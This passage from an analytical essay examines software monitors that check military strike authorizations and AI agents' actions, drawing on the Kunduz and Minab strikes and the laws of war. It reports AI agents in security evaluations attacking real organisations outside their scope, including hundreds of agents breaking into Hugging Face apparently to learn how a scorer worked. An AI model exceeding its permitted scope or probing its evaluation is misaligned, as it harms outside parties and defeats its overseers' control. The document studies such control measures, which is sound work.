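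However, the crew might have overridden a refusal, because they had just seen the system point to an empty field and had some reason to blame the coordinates. The same fault could also have caused a wrong refusal. If the crew had found the correct building by eye while the system was misaligned, the monitor would probably have placed the building about 300 metres from the approved coordinates and blocked the approved strike. As with the clinic in the worked example, the monitor should return "undetermined" when the possible error is too large.

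MSF reached an American officer by telephone about 12 minutes after the firing began, but the headquarters did not understand what was happening until the crew had finished firing. Rechecking the authorization before every burst would have helped only if somebody had promptly entered the new information.

The investigation also found that some personnel had failed to comply with the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. It did not conclude that they had committed a war crime, because they had not intended to hit a hospital. MSF called for an independent inquiry.

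### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary American military investigation had found the United States responsible. An Israeli military spokesperson told Human Rights Watch (2026) that the Israeli military was not aware of any Israeli strikes in the area. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility.

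The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) gives the fullest account of the American process. It relies on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation. These officials know the evidence, but nobody outside the Pentagon can check their version against the unpublished report, and some of them may want to blame particular people or policies.

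American records reportedly still classified the school site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. It had once been part of a Guard compound. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes satellite images that show a single compound in 2013, and a fence and a separate school entrance in 2016. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The preliminary investigation found that Central Command had produced the strike coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to Daily Sabah's *US probe finds American forces behind strike on Iranian elementary school*.

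At least one analyst had noticed the changes by 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database for targeting. If the officials are right, the target record was wrong for years while a better record went unread in that other system.

A United Nations fact-finding mission described the basis for the strike somewhat differently in September. It found that the United States had relied on intelligence about a senior Iranian commander at the site without adequately verifying it, according to the Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission found no evidence of military use of the school. It rejected the possibility that missiles meant for the neighbouring base had hit the school by accident (Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had acted recklessly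 and committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack.

Both accounts could be true, since planners might have had an old entry for the building and a new report about a commander. If the order was to destroy a fixed Guard facility, the strike would match it in every field and a monitor would pass it. An order that depended on the commander's presence could require recent, confirmed evidence of it, and a monitor could have rejected the strike if that evidence was missing. The Pentagon has not published the order or disclosed whether the school was on the no-strike list.

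A check on the age of the intelligence might have helped under either account. *The New Arab* reports that three sources told CNN that officials had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, although the Pentagon's target-development platform displayed alerts. An authorization check could turn such an alert into a requirement, so that the strike would need either a new verification or a waiver from a named officer with the power to grant one.

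Investigators found that outdated imagery contributed to the attack, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. If something like the 90-day limit in the 2015 American instruction still applied, a program could also have rejected the strike based on the imagery's date alone. But a new photograph would have helped only if somebody had examined it, since images showing the changes had been available for years.

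Human reviewers might also have caught the error. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the Pentagon had cut several civilian protection teams by about 90%, and that Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the school site. Their reviews were optional but had become routine, and they included mapping the civilians around a target. That work is closer to a harm-based check than to an authorization check. It is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the school.

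The staff were also under time pressure, with more than 1,000 targets hit in the first 24 hours. War on the Rocks calculates that this pace leaves about 86 seconds per targeting decision. That average assumes decisions are made one after another, but staffs can review planned targets in parallel or well before a war. Officials nevertheless said the demand for an overwhelming first attack had shortened the time for finalising targets.

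### Conflicting death tolls

Most published tolls come from Iranian officials or media. DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026) gives the most detailed breakdown, from Minab's general prosecutor. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) includes the UN mission's figure. The International Commission of Jurists (2026), an organisation of judges and lawyers, gave a higher toll in March. *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, repeats a figure from Iran's Press TV.

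| Origin of the figure | Deaths | Children among them | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minab's general prosecutor, April | 156 | 120 pupils | DeCamp |
| UN fact-finding mission, September | At least 156 | Most of the dead | YAC News |
| American news investigation, September | More than 150 | At least 123 | Los Angeles Times |
| Press TV, November | 168 | 123 | Sputnik |
| International Commission of Jurists, March | At least 175 | Mainly girls | Its own statement |
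| Iranian state media, cited in July | 182 | 168 | The New Arab |

The number 168 was probably a total at first, and some reports later gave it as the number of children. The News reported that in March the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, used it for pupils, teachers, staff and their loved ones together. Press TV also gave it as a total in November. The highest toll in the table adds 14 teachers to 168 children, so it may count some people twice.

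The prosecutor's figure is easier to examine because it comes with a breakdown that adds up to the total: 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. It is still an Iranian government figure. In March an Iranian-American journalist said in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* that nobody had independently confirmed the toll, and the US government had not confirmed one either.

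### The unfinished investigation and AI's part

In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that a general from outside Central Command would investigate the strike. By September, officials were saying that the report had been nearly complete for several months. In October, The Straits Times reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold it until after the American elections on 3 November at the earliest, while a Pentagon official said the investigation was still going on. Both houses of Congress were considering provisions to force the report's release.

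The Pentagon had not officially named the causes by 22 November, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian news item based on reporting in The Atlantic. By then, Iran had started legal proceedings in the United States and four European countries.

In May, Lyngaas wrote in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that it was not yet clear whether AI had played any role in the error. But the officials quoted in September said that some Central Command personnel had relied too heavily on the AI in the Maven Smart System. Maven, made by Palantir, combines many kinds of intelligence and helps staff manage targets.

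According to these officials, staff entered the school site into Maven with its old classification, and it appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. Some personnel expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind targets, and a person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies.

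If this account is correct, the error was in the data before Maven processed it, and people trusted the software to make a check that it may never have made. The account doesn't establish whether an AI model or people using Maven's other tools ranked the school as a target. It is also unclear whether the alerts in CNN's report appeared in Maven, or whether anyone working on this target saw one. War on the Rocks reports that Maven ran Anthropic's Claude model and helped generate and prioritise targets during the war, but does not link Claude to the school. Hegseth told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions", which could be true even if AI had proposed the school as a target to the officer who approved the strike.

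### AI agents given offensive security tasks

Developers sometimes ask AI agents to break into computers, to measure the agents' abilities or to find weaknesses before criminals do. Breaking into a test machine may be the agent's assignment, but the same attack on a company's server may be a crime. A harm-based check would score both attacks the same. They differ in whether the target is within the agent's scope, the list of systems it has permission to attack.

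On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. In *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, Anadolu Agency (2026) identified the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model. Malicious software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

The agents could evidently reach systems that Anthropic had not meant to include. An authorization check with a correct list of test machines would have refused the first action against each outside system. But if engineers generated the list from the same faulty settings as the test, it could include the outside systems, and the monitor would approve the breach. The Belgrade reviewers had a similar problem because the databases they used to check the target contained the same mistake. Engineers should therefore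 compile the monitor's list separately from the test's configuration.

Another breach in July involved many more agents. During an OpenAI security evaluation, supposedly isolated agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and concluded that it seemed aimed mainly at understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked. A monitor would not have needed to know the reason for the attack, because Hugging Face was outside the scope.

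The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how often AI agents attacked targets outside their scope. The tests were fully simulated, so no real organisation was at risk. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The rates show that a newer model can leave its scope more often than an older one. They do not measure how often the public version of Astra would do so, because AISI tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off.

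In all of these cases, the agents could reach more systems than they had permission to attack. Developers can reduce this gap by disconnecting the test network from everything else, and a monitor that checks each action can limit the harm if that isolation fails. Armed forces are less able to isolate weapons, because an armed drone can usually reach many objects that are not on its target list, so they must rely more on the monitor.

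Checking the immediate target against a list may not be enough, either, because an agent acting on a permitted system can affect others that depend on it. The monitor would also need a map of the connections between systems, like the one in the evacuation experiments.

### How often the check would stop valid actions

The three strikes and the real breaches are known because something went wrong. These cases can suggest which rules would have caught a particular error, but they include no ordinary, valid strikes to test those rules on. Hindsight also makes the rules look easier to write than they are. After Belgrade, it was easy to propose a ban on estimating coordinates from street numbers, but a staff in April 1999 would have had to choose that rule from hundreds of possible precautions.

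A rule requiring recent confirmation of each target's use might have saved the school, but it could also require analysts to review many valid targets. Suppose, hypothetically, that a force plans to strike 1,000 targets on the first day of a war, and nobody has confirmed the use of 300 of them in the past year. One of the 300 is now a school. Under the rule, all 300 go to analysts, though 299 of them are valid targets. At 30 minutes each, the reviews take 150 hours, or seven and a half hours for a team of 20. The staff could manage this in the weeks before a planned attack, but if the referrals arrived on the last night, the staff would be tempted to waive them all.

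The Pentagon reported hitting 13,000 targets in the first weeks of the war, according to 72news.ru. If a check wrongly refused 2% of 13,000 valid strikes, it would delay or prevent 260 of them. No public evidence shows whether the real rate would be closer to 0.2% or 20%.

Armed forces could estimate how often the check would wrongly refuse valid strikes by running it on a random sample of their past strikes, including those that went as planned, using only the records available at the time. Reviewers who did not know the outcomes would then decide whether each refusal was correct. If the check wrongly refused three of 300 valid strikes, the estimated rate would be 1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.2% to 2.9%.

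Unlike the real incidents, the AISI simulation has a known set of runs, but its published rates count only the runs in which an agent completed an attack outside the scope. To measure wrong refusals, testers would also have to run a monitor on the agents' permitted work.

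## Judgments in military authorizations that resist formalization

A program could have caught the error at Kunduz because the order and the aim point were both given as coordinates. Other parts of an authorization depend on words such as "hostile", "feasible" and "excessive". A program has to replace these words with something it can measure, such as a speed, a distance or a confidence score, and the replacement sometimes gives a different answer than the original word would.

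In October 2025 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper on weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. The ICRC reissued it in March 2026 with an executive summary and editorial updates. Both versions argue that people must judge whether an attack is lawful, and the paper's examples show why several legal terms are hard to turn into instructions for a machine.

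### Hostile acts and hostile intent

The US standing rules permit self-defence against "a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent". A hostile act is an attack or other use of force, so sensors can often detect one, as when radar traces a shell back to the battery that fired it. Hostile intent is a threat of imminent force, so a program would have to predict what somebody is about to do.

For a car approaching the brigade's checkpoint at night, a drafter could encode hostile intent as a speed above 60 km/h, a distance under 200 metres and two ignored warnings. A driver with failed brakes would meet all three conditions, while an attacker who drove slowly and obeyed the warnings would not. An enemy who learned the limits could also stop just short of meeting them. Extra conditions would correct particular mistakes, but the program would still measure only signs of intent.

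Soldiers learn this judgment partly from examples. *Rules of Engagement Dilemma Training*, an American list of exercises from 1995, includes three versions of a large crowd approaching. The crowd appears angry in one, appears jubilant in another, and has unknown intentions in the third. A program that measured only the crowd's size and speed could not tell these versions apart. The list also distinguishes rocks thrown by a person the soldiers can see from rocks thrown from an unknown location.

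When a force has been declared hostile, the program does not have to judge intent, but it must still determine who belongs to that force, which is easy for a warship and hard for a man in civilian clothes.

### Self-defence

The Joint Chiefs of Staff call unit self-defence an "inherent right and obligation", so refusing is not automatically the safe choice for a monitor. If it wrongly blocks defensive fire, it can cause a commander to fail in a duty.

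A drafter could allow the drone to return fire at any battery that radar has tracked firing on the brigade within the past two minutes. This rule would not cover a battery that is about to fire its first shell. It would also permit an attack on a crew that fired 90 seconds ago and has since surrendered. A shorter period would make the second error less likely but give the drone less time to respond.

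The right of self-defense also belongs to commanders of units, and its wording does not settle what may be done to protect a drone. If a missile crew threatens only the aircraft, somebody has to decide whether saving it justifies killing the crew. The force should make that policy choice before the flight.

### Positive identification

American forces usually require positive identification before an attack. A rules card for the 2003 invasion of Iraq defined it as "a reasonable certainty that the proposed target is a legitimate military target". Soldiers who lacked that certainty had to contact the next higher commander, much as a monitor refers an "undetermined" action to a person.

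A monitor that used an image classifier's score to judge reasonable certainty would also need a current estimate of civilian traffic, because the same score can imply different levels of certainty in different places. Suppose a classifier recognises 95% of mobile radars and mistakes 2% of civilian trucks for radars. In an area with two radars and 200 trucks, it would flag an average of 1.9 radars and four trucks, so only about a third of the flagged objects would be radars. In a desert with two radars and no trucks, every flagged object would be a radar.

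Some targets are much easier to distinguish than others. The ICRC observes that a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon designed to detect a type of enemy submarine. Fleeing civilians could easily trigger a weapon designed to attack the ordinary utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over.

Even a classifier that identified every enemy soldier correctly could not fully determine which are legitimate targets, because legitimacy is a legal matter. A soldier who has surrendered, for example, is no longer a legitimate target.

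### Proportionality and casualty ceilings

The law forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". A casualty ceiling limits the harm without weighing it against that advantage. Suppose an order sets a ceiling of five expected civilian deaths per strike, and staff consider these cases.

| Target | Expected civilian deaths | Military advantage | Ceiling of five | Legal test |
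|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only radar covering a route that a rescue force must fly tonight | 7 | High | Refuses | May permit |
| The same radar after the rescue force has turned back and a smaller bomb has become available | 3 | Very low | Allows | May well prohibit |
| Ten radars in one air-defence network | 4 per strike, 40 in total | Small for each, large if the network fails | Allows all ten | Depends partly on whether the strikes form one attack |

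The ceiling allows some strikes that the legal test prohibits and blocks others that it permits. Lowering the ceiling to two would stop the second strike, but it would also block more lawful strikes.

If *H* is the expected harm and *c* the ceiling, the program tests whether *H* ≤ *c*. To include the military advantage *A*, it could test whether *H* ≤ *kA*, where *k* is the harm that one unit of advantage can justify. Somebody would have to put deaths, injuries and damaged buildings on one scale, measure military advantage on another and choose *k*. The invented values in the ethical governor's table reflect choices of this kind. A commander could adopt such a formula as policy and the monitor would enforce it, but the legal question would remain open.

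Even *H* is hard to define. The ICRC counts all reasonably foreseeable harm, direct and indirect, with no fixed limit in time or distance. If a bomb cuts the power to a pumping station, the harm may include illness from dirty water weeks later. A ceiling based on deaths from the blast would omit that illness.

The ten radars raise a different problem, which is whether to assess the strikes together or separately. The United States, Britain, France and several other countries say that attackers should assess the advantage of an attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this for strikes that belong to a single attack with defined limits, and gives the example of a group of weapons launched at radars as part of an attack on an air-defence system. For unrelated strikes, attackers must assess each advantage separately. A monitor that reviews one bomb at a time cannot assess an attack as a whole unless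 somebody has recorded which strikes belong together and why.

A ceiling can still help decide who should review a strike, just as a collateral damage estimate can determine who may approve one. In the example, the strike with seven expected deaths would go to a general, who could weigh the rescue mission against the harm. The strike with three would still need an officer's judgment, because a low death estimate does not make it lawful.

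### Feasible precautions

Attackers must take "all feasible precautions" to avoid or minimise civilian harm. The ICRC explains "feasible" as what is practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. To judge feasibility, someone has to compare the planned attack with the available alternatives.

The usual encoding is a checklist of precautions, such as recent imagery, an approved weapon and an advance warning where one is possible. Suppose the drone has completed its checklist for site 14 when a bus stops beside the radar at 02:40. The colonel's order allows the strike until 04:00, so a person would probably wait for the bus to leave. A monitor that checks only the list would allow the strike with the bus still there. A drafter who anticipated this could add a limit on the number of people nearby, but the list would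 still lack some other simple precaution.

According to the ICRC, neither instructions issued before an attack nor a technical feature such as automatic deactivation is a sufficient precaution on its own. The duty to cancel or suspend an unlawful attack continues as circumstances change. If another available weapon would let a person intervene and reduce civilian harm, the law may require the force to use that weapon instead. A monitor that reviews only a drone's proposals would not check whether another unit has such a weapon.

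### Protection that changes

Civilians are protected "unless and for such time as they directly participate in hostilities". Whether somebody is participating can depend on their purpose. In an example from the ICRC, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base remains protected if the motive is personal gain, but loses protection while taking part if the aim is to help the enemy. Video of the theft could look the same in both cases.

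A vehicle's status can also change within an hour. If the enemy requisitions a civilian truck to carry soldiers to the front, the truck contributes to military action only while it is used that way. A monitor could store the label "military" with an expiry time, but setting that time would require guessing when the military use will end.

Soldiers can gain protection within seconds by surrendering or being wounded. The ICRC notes that sensors may record similar movements when one soldier puts down a weapon to surrender and another prepares to shoulder one and attack. A program can treat every uncertain case as protected, which would follow the presumption of civilian status in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, but it still needs a threshold for how much doubt is enough. The ICRC would assess whether the circumstances provide sufficient indicators to warrant an attack, which again requires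 human judgment.

### Commander's intent

In American doctrine, commander's intent is a statement of "the purpose of the operation and the desired military end state". Subordinates use it to decide what to do when the plan no longer fits the situation.

Suppose the colonel wants site 14 destroyed so that transport aircraft can pass at 05:00, and headquarters cancels the flight at 02:15. The strike still matches the target, place and time in the order, but it no longer serves its purpose. A drafter could handle the cancellation by making the authorization depend on the status of the flight. That condition would not cover a case where the enemy moves a second radar onto the same route, which would also make the strike pointless.

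A commander's intent can also be a reason to go beyond the written order. If the crew had moved the radar 400 metres outside the named area, an officer might report the move and attack the radar anyway, confident that the colonel would approve. An AI agent with the same freedom could defend almost any attack by appealing to the mission's purpose. A safer design would let the agent use the intent as a reason to hold fire and ask, but never as authority to attack something the order does not cover. The force would lose some useful initiative as a result.

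### Schieman's three obstacles

Schieman, who teaches at the US Military Academy, explains why it would be hard for a machine to follow the laws of war even if it had the complete text. He concedes that technology may eventually overcome all three obstacles he describes.

The rules in the laws differ in how general they are and in whether they permit, require or forbid something. One of Schieman's examples of a specific instruction is to rinse a dish and put it in the dishwasher if the machine is empty. A rule to treat people with respect applies in far more situations. The languages in the earlier sections can express most of these differences, but none of them derives the specific rules that a general rule implies. Staff officers derive some of those rules when they write an order.

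Words in the rules also shift in meaning. Additional Protocol I requires attackers at sea or in the air to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. This rule can be strict or restrict very little, because "reasonable" can set a high or a low standard. Schieman argues that the standard depends on the norms of the community using the word, which a program cannot find in the text of the rule.

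The third obstacle is that people rarely apply one rule at a time. The 1907 Hague Regulations prohibit killing enemies "treacherously", and lawyers have generally read this as a ban on assassination in wartime, although the text does not mention it. Rules can also conflict. The Geneva Conventions protect marked medical vehicles so that the wounded can get care. According to Schieman, soldiers' rules of engagement during counter-insurgency operations often let them attack unmarked vehicles even when they seemed to be giving medical help. Fighters had used such vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence. A program that checks only for a red cross or crescent would follow the wording of the Geneva rule but could defeat its purpose.

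These obstacles are serious for a monitor that judges lawfulness. They affect an authorization check less, because the check only applies an order that people have already narrowed to a particular target and time. But the same obstacles arise whenever the order itself uses a term such as "hostile intent" or "reasonable".

Schieman also considers the objection that commanders need only machines that behave lawfully, whether or not they understand the law. He replies that a machine trained on examples of lawful conduct would learn something close to the ban on targeting civilians, but perhaps with exceptions nobody intended. This is a good reason to distrust a trained model's judgment in unfamiliar cases. It is a weaker reason to distrust ordinary code with an explicit prohibition, since people can read the rule and find any exception. His claim that trained models perform badly outside their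 training describes older models, and the weakness may be smaller in current ones.

### The argument from the limits of computation

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, argue that no computer can reliably make some moral choices, even when a right choice exists and the computer has all the information. In their example, an engineer who may be a saboteur delivers software for a railway switch, along with its source code. A robot must release her if the software is safe and detain her if any input could make it send a train towards workers. In a military version, a drone inspects the software driving a car and may use deadly force only if the program is malicious.

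The argument rests on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop. Suppose a program *A* could always do this correctly. A programmer could then build *A*′, which takes a program's code and runs *A* to check whether that program would stop when run on its own code. If *A* outputs yes, *A*′ runs forever. If *A* outputs no, *A*′ stops. When *A*′ runs on its own code, it therefore does the opposite of what *A* outputs, so *A* cannot exist.

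Requiring the railway software to be fast does not help. For any program *B*, we can write switch software that runs the first *n* steps of *B* when it receives an input of length *n*, and sends the train towards the workers only if *B* stops within those steps. This software always finishes quickly, but some input makes it dangerous if and only if *B* eventually stops. A robot that could always identify dangerous software could therefore solve the halting problem.

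Under the theorem, a program can fail in three ways: it can wrongly answer yes, wrongly answer no, or give no definite answer. A monitor that may return "undetermined" can always avoid the first two. For example, it could search for a dangerous input for one second, look for a proof that none exists, and return "undetermined" if it finds neither. The theorem implies that such a monitor would return "undetermined" for infinitely many programs, but not that a force would often meet one of them. Englert and colleagues acknowledge that the hard cases may be rare and contrived.

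Most authorization checks do not raise the problem. Comparing coordinates with a boundary takes a fixed number of steps, and a monitor that reviews each action does not have to predict everything the agent might do. The theorem would matter if an order allowed a cyber attack only on software that could never affect a hospital. Englert and colleagues recommend that manufacturers supply a machine-checkable proof that their software meets its specification. The software can then be checked without having to find a proof first.

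An "undetermined" verdict helps only if somebody can act on it or the agent can safely wait. In the railway example, waiting keeps a possibly innocent engineer in custody.

Nobody has yet defined proportionality as a function that takes the facts of an attack and returns "excessive" or "not excessive". The theorem therefore does not explain the difficulty with proportionality, because there is no function to prove uncomputable. Faster computers and better algorithms would not supply the definition.

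### Whether the law requires a person to judge

The ICRC maintains that the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions "presuppose context-specific human judgement". Machines may carry out technical tasks, but people must determine whether an attack is lawful and remain accountable for that decision. In the ICRC's view, an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates it. At that point, the person must be satisfied that every strike the weapon might make, throughout its area and period of operation, will be lawful.

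This standard is hard to meet with a weapon that searches for any target matching a general profile. The order for site 14 comes closer to meeting it, because the colonel has chosen one object and a two-hour period. A weapon does not fall within the ICRC's definition just because it locks on to a predefined target autonomously. It probably would fall within the definition if the order were to attack any enemy radar in the area.

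The ICRC wants a treaty to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. Other autonomous weapons could target only objects that are military by nature, such as radars and tanks, and the treaty would restrict the duration, area and scale of their use. A monitor could check many of these limits. The ICRC objects to delegating the legal judgment to machines, which is compatible with encoding limits that people have chosen.

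Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that the law does not require a human decision because the rules on precautions prescribe an analysis without requiring a person to perform it. He says the standard should be the "best application possible" instead of the "best application humanly possible". He quotes Ney, who said in a 2019 speech that human control can be useful but should not be "an end in itself". Greece and Germany support a legal requirement for some human control, while Britain has said that direct human involvement in every detailed action may be neither practical nor desirable.

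Jensen's argument concerns what the law would allow a sufficiently capable machine to do. He does not show that any existing machine can judge proportionality, and he agrees that states may not use a weapon that cannot comply with the law. Unless someone demonstrates that ability, his position and the ICRC's both, in practice, leave proportionality judgments to people rather than to a monitor.

In a 2024 essay for the Lieber Institute, Vestner is more optimistic about using rules of engagement to regulate military AI. He argues that they combine political, military, legal and ethical considerations, can be specific to one mission and can change as events develop. They usually include a "cascading letter of authority", which states who may change which limits. They could also specify whether a person must control a system directly or only supervise it, when a commander must seek legal advice,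 and whether an algorithm that develops new features needs another legal review.

The essay makes a good case that ROE can connect abstract law to a particular mission. But a rule to seek legal advice leaves the judgment to the lawyer. A rule to report unexpected events is also hard to encode, because nobody can list unexpected events in advance. A program can flag readings outside a normal range, but it would miss a strange event that produces normal readings. The flexibility of ROE is also a weakness, since the government that wrote a limit can quickly loosen it. The ICRC prefers a treaty partly because states disagree about which limits existing law already imposes.

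### Four reasons an element resists encoding

Some terms are only vague, and a drafter can make them precise by choosing a definition. If "near the clinic" could mean within 200 or 500 metres, an officer can pick 500 and write it down. Strikes at 490 and 510 metres will then get different verdicts because of an arbitrary cutoff, but everyone will know the rule.

Other terms are open because their drafters wanted to leave a choice to the person on the spot. Jensen quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who suggests that vagueness in the law may be "by design". It leaves room for context and expert judgment, and lets commanders defend a decision later by appealing to their experience. Replacing "excessive" with even a sensible number would remove that choice. An encoder should therefore ask whoever wrote a rule whether a gap is an oversight or deliberately leaves discretion.

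Sometimes the rule is clear but the facts needed to apply it are unknown. No camera can show whether a thief intends to sell a stolen rifle or give it to the enemy. Better sensors and reports from people on the ground can reduce this problem, but defining the rule's terms more clearly cannot.

The monitor may also lack a precise rule because a coalition partner keeps it secret. The partner could keep its rules on its own computer and answer yes or no to each proposed strike, but repeated questions would still reveal the rules. If a secret minimum distance lies between 0 and 1,000 metres, ten well-chosen questions can locate it to within a metre, because each answer halves the remaining range. The partner would have to limit the questions or refer unusual ones to an officer.

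Sharing every rule would not produce a common verdict either. *Marine Corps Embassy Security Guards and other special security*, a section of a US Navy training manual, states that American forces will follow their own ROE if a coalition cannot agree on common ones. Countries also differ on what a white flag means. The ICRC lists Canada and the United States among those that treat it as a wish to negotiate, and Belgium and France among those that treat it as a surrender. Even a monitor that always recognised a white flag would need to know whose rules applied.

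### Encoding the limits and recording the judgments

The strongest reply to these difficulties is to divide the work. Software checks the limits, people make the judgments, and the order records who made each one. An invented record for site 14 might read:

```
Judgment:   expected civilian harm is not excessive
Made by:    brigade commander, 22:40
Based on:   collateral damage estimate 3
            imagery taken at 21:15
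Lapses if:  the weapon or aim point changes
            sensors detect more than 4 people within 200 m
            headquarters cancels the 05:00 flight
            the time reaches 04:00
```

The monitor can leave the meaning of "excessive" to an empowered officer. It checks that the officer made the judgment, that the estimate is still current, and that none of the listed events has happened. If the sensors count more than four people when the bus stops beside the radar, the judgment lapses and the monitor refers the strike to an officer.

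This record improves on an order that contains only a signature. It separates the officer's conclusion from the facts behind it, so investigators can later see which was wrong. It also makes the officer consider in advance what would change the decision. Commanders would find it harder to invent a justification afterwards, though some may dislike the record for that reason.

The record proves that somebody made a judgment, but not that they made it well, since an officer could approve 40 identical records in ten minutes. The list of conditions under which the authorization lapses will also be incomplete, so the officer remains responsible for reviewing the strike as new information arrives. Treating the record as final would conflict with the continuing duty to cancel unlawful attacks.

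Writing good lapse conditions requires several kinds of expertise. The *Operational Law Handbook 2020* tells military lawyers to become familiar with weapons and tells operators to learn the legal limits, because they "must speak the same language" to provide effective ROE. Encoding the conditions requires programmers as well. Someone has to notice, for example, that the lawyer's "people nearby" includes people inside a bus, while the programmer is using a sensor that counts only people in view.

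The division of work may also leave hard decisions to junior staff. During the negotiations on Additional Protocol I, the Swiss delegation objected that the phrase "those who plan or decide upon an attack" might burden junior personnel with responsibilities that belonged to their superiors. A duty officer who has two minutes to decide on an "undetermined" strike at 03:00 could bear the same burden. The order should name someone with enough authority and information to decide, and let that person refuse.

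### How much remains checkable

No public study measures what share of a real operation a monitor could check, but the share depends heavily on the mission. Software could check most of the conditions for a strike on a fixed radar in an empty desert. For a patrol in a crowded city, it could check whether the patrol stayed within its boundaries, but little about intent and civilian status, which are the main questions there. An agent's routine actions, such as flying a route or sending a file, are easier to check than its attacks.

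The share of fields that a program can read overstates how often a monitor can authorise a strike, because the verdict "authorised" requires every condition to be true. If a strike has ten conditions, and the monitor can settle each one 95% of the time independently of the others, it can settle all ten only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). If one condition needs a human judgment, the monitor can't authorise the strike unless a person has already supplied that judgment.

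One false condition is enough to refuse an action, so encoded limits are better at stopping clearly unauthorised actions than at establishing that an action is acceptable.

An officer may forget this difference after seeing "authorised" hundreds of times. The staff who expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence reportedly made a similar mistake. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 strikes have a problem that only human judgment could reveal, and that officers catch 12 of them without the monitor. If clean verdicts make the officers less careful and they catch only six, six more bad strikes go ahead. The monitor would then have to prevent more than six comparable errors of other kinds to make the operation safer overall. These numbers are invented. A force should measure the real effect in exercises by planting faulty strikes among valid ones, with and without the monitor.

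People in war normally rely on checks made by others. Jensen describes Ekelhof's example of a pilot who cannot see the target through bad weather and depends on the aircraft's systems and on the staff who validated the target earlier. That trust is reasonable if the staff did that work. Jensen also cites Roff and Moyes, who argue that pressing "fire" because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, is not human control in any substantive sense.

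The monitor's display can help distinguish the two situations. "Authorised" is a poor label for a strike that only matches its recorded limits. A better display for site 14 would show that the target, area and time match, that the brigade commander judged the civilian harm acceptable at 22:40, and that nobody has checked for signs of surrender since 02:10.
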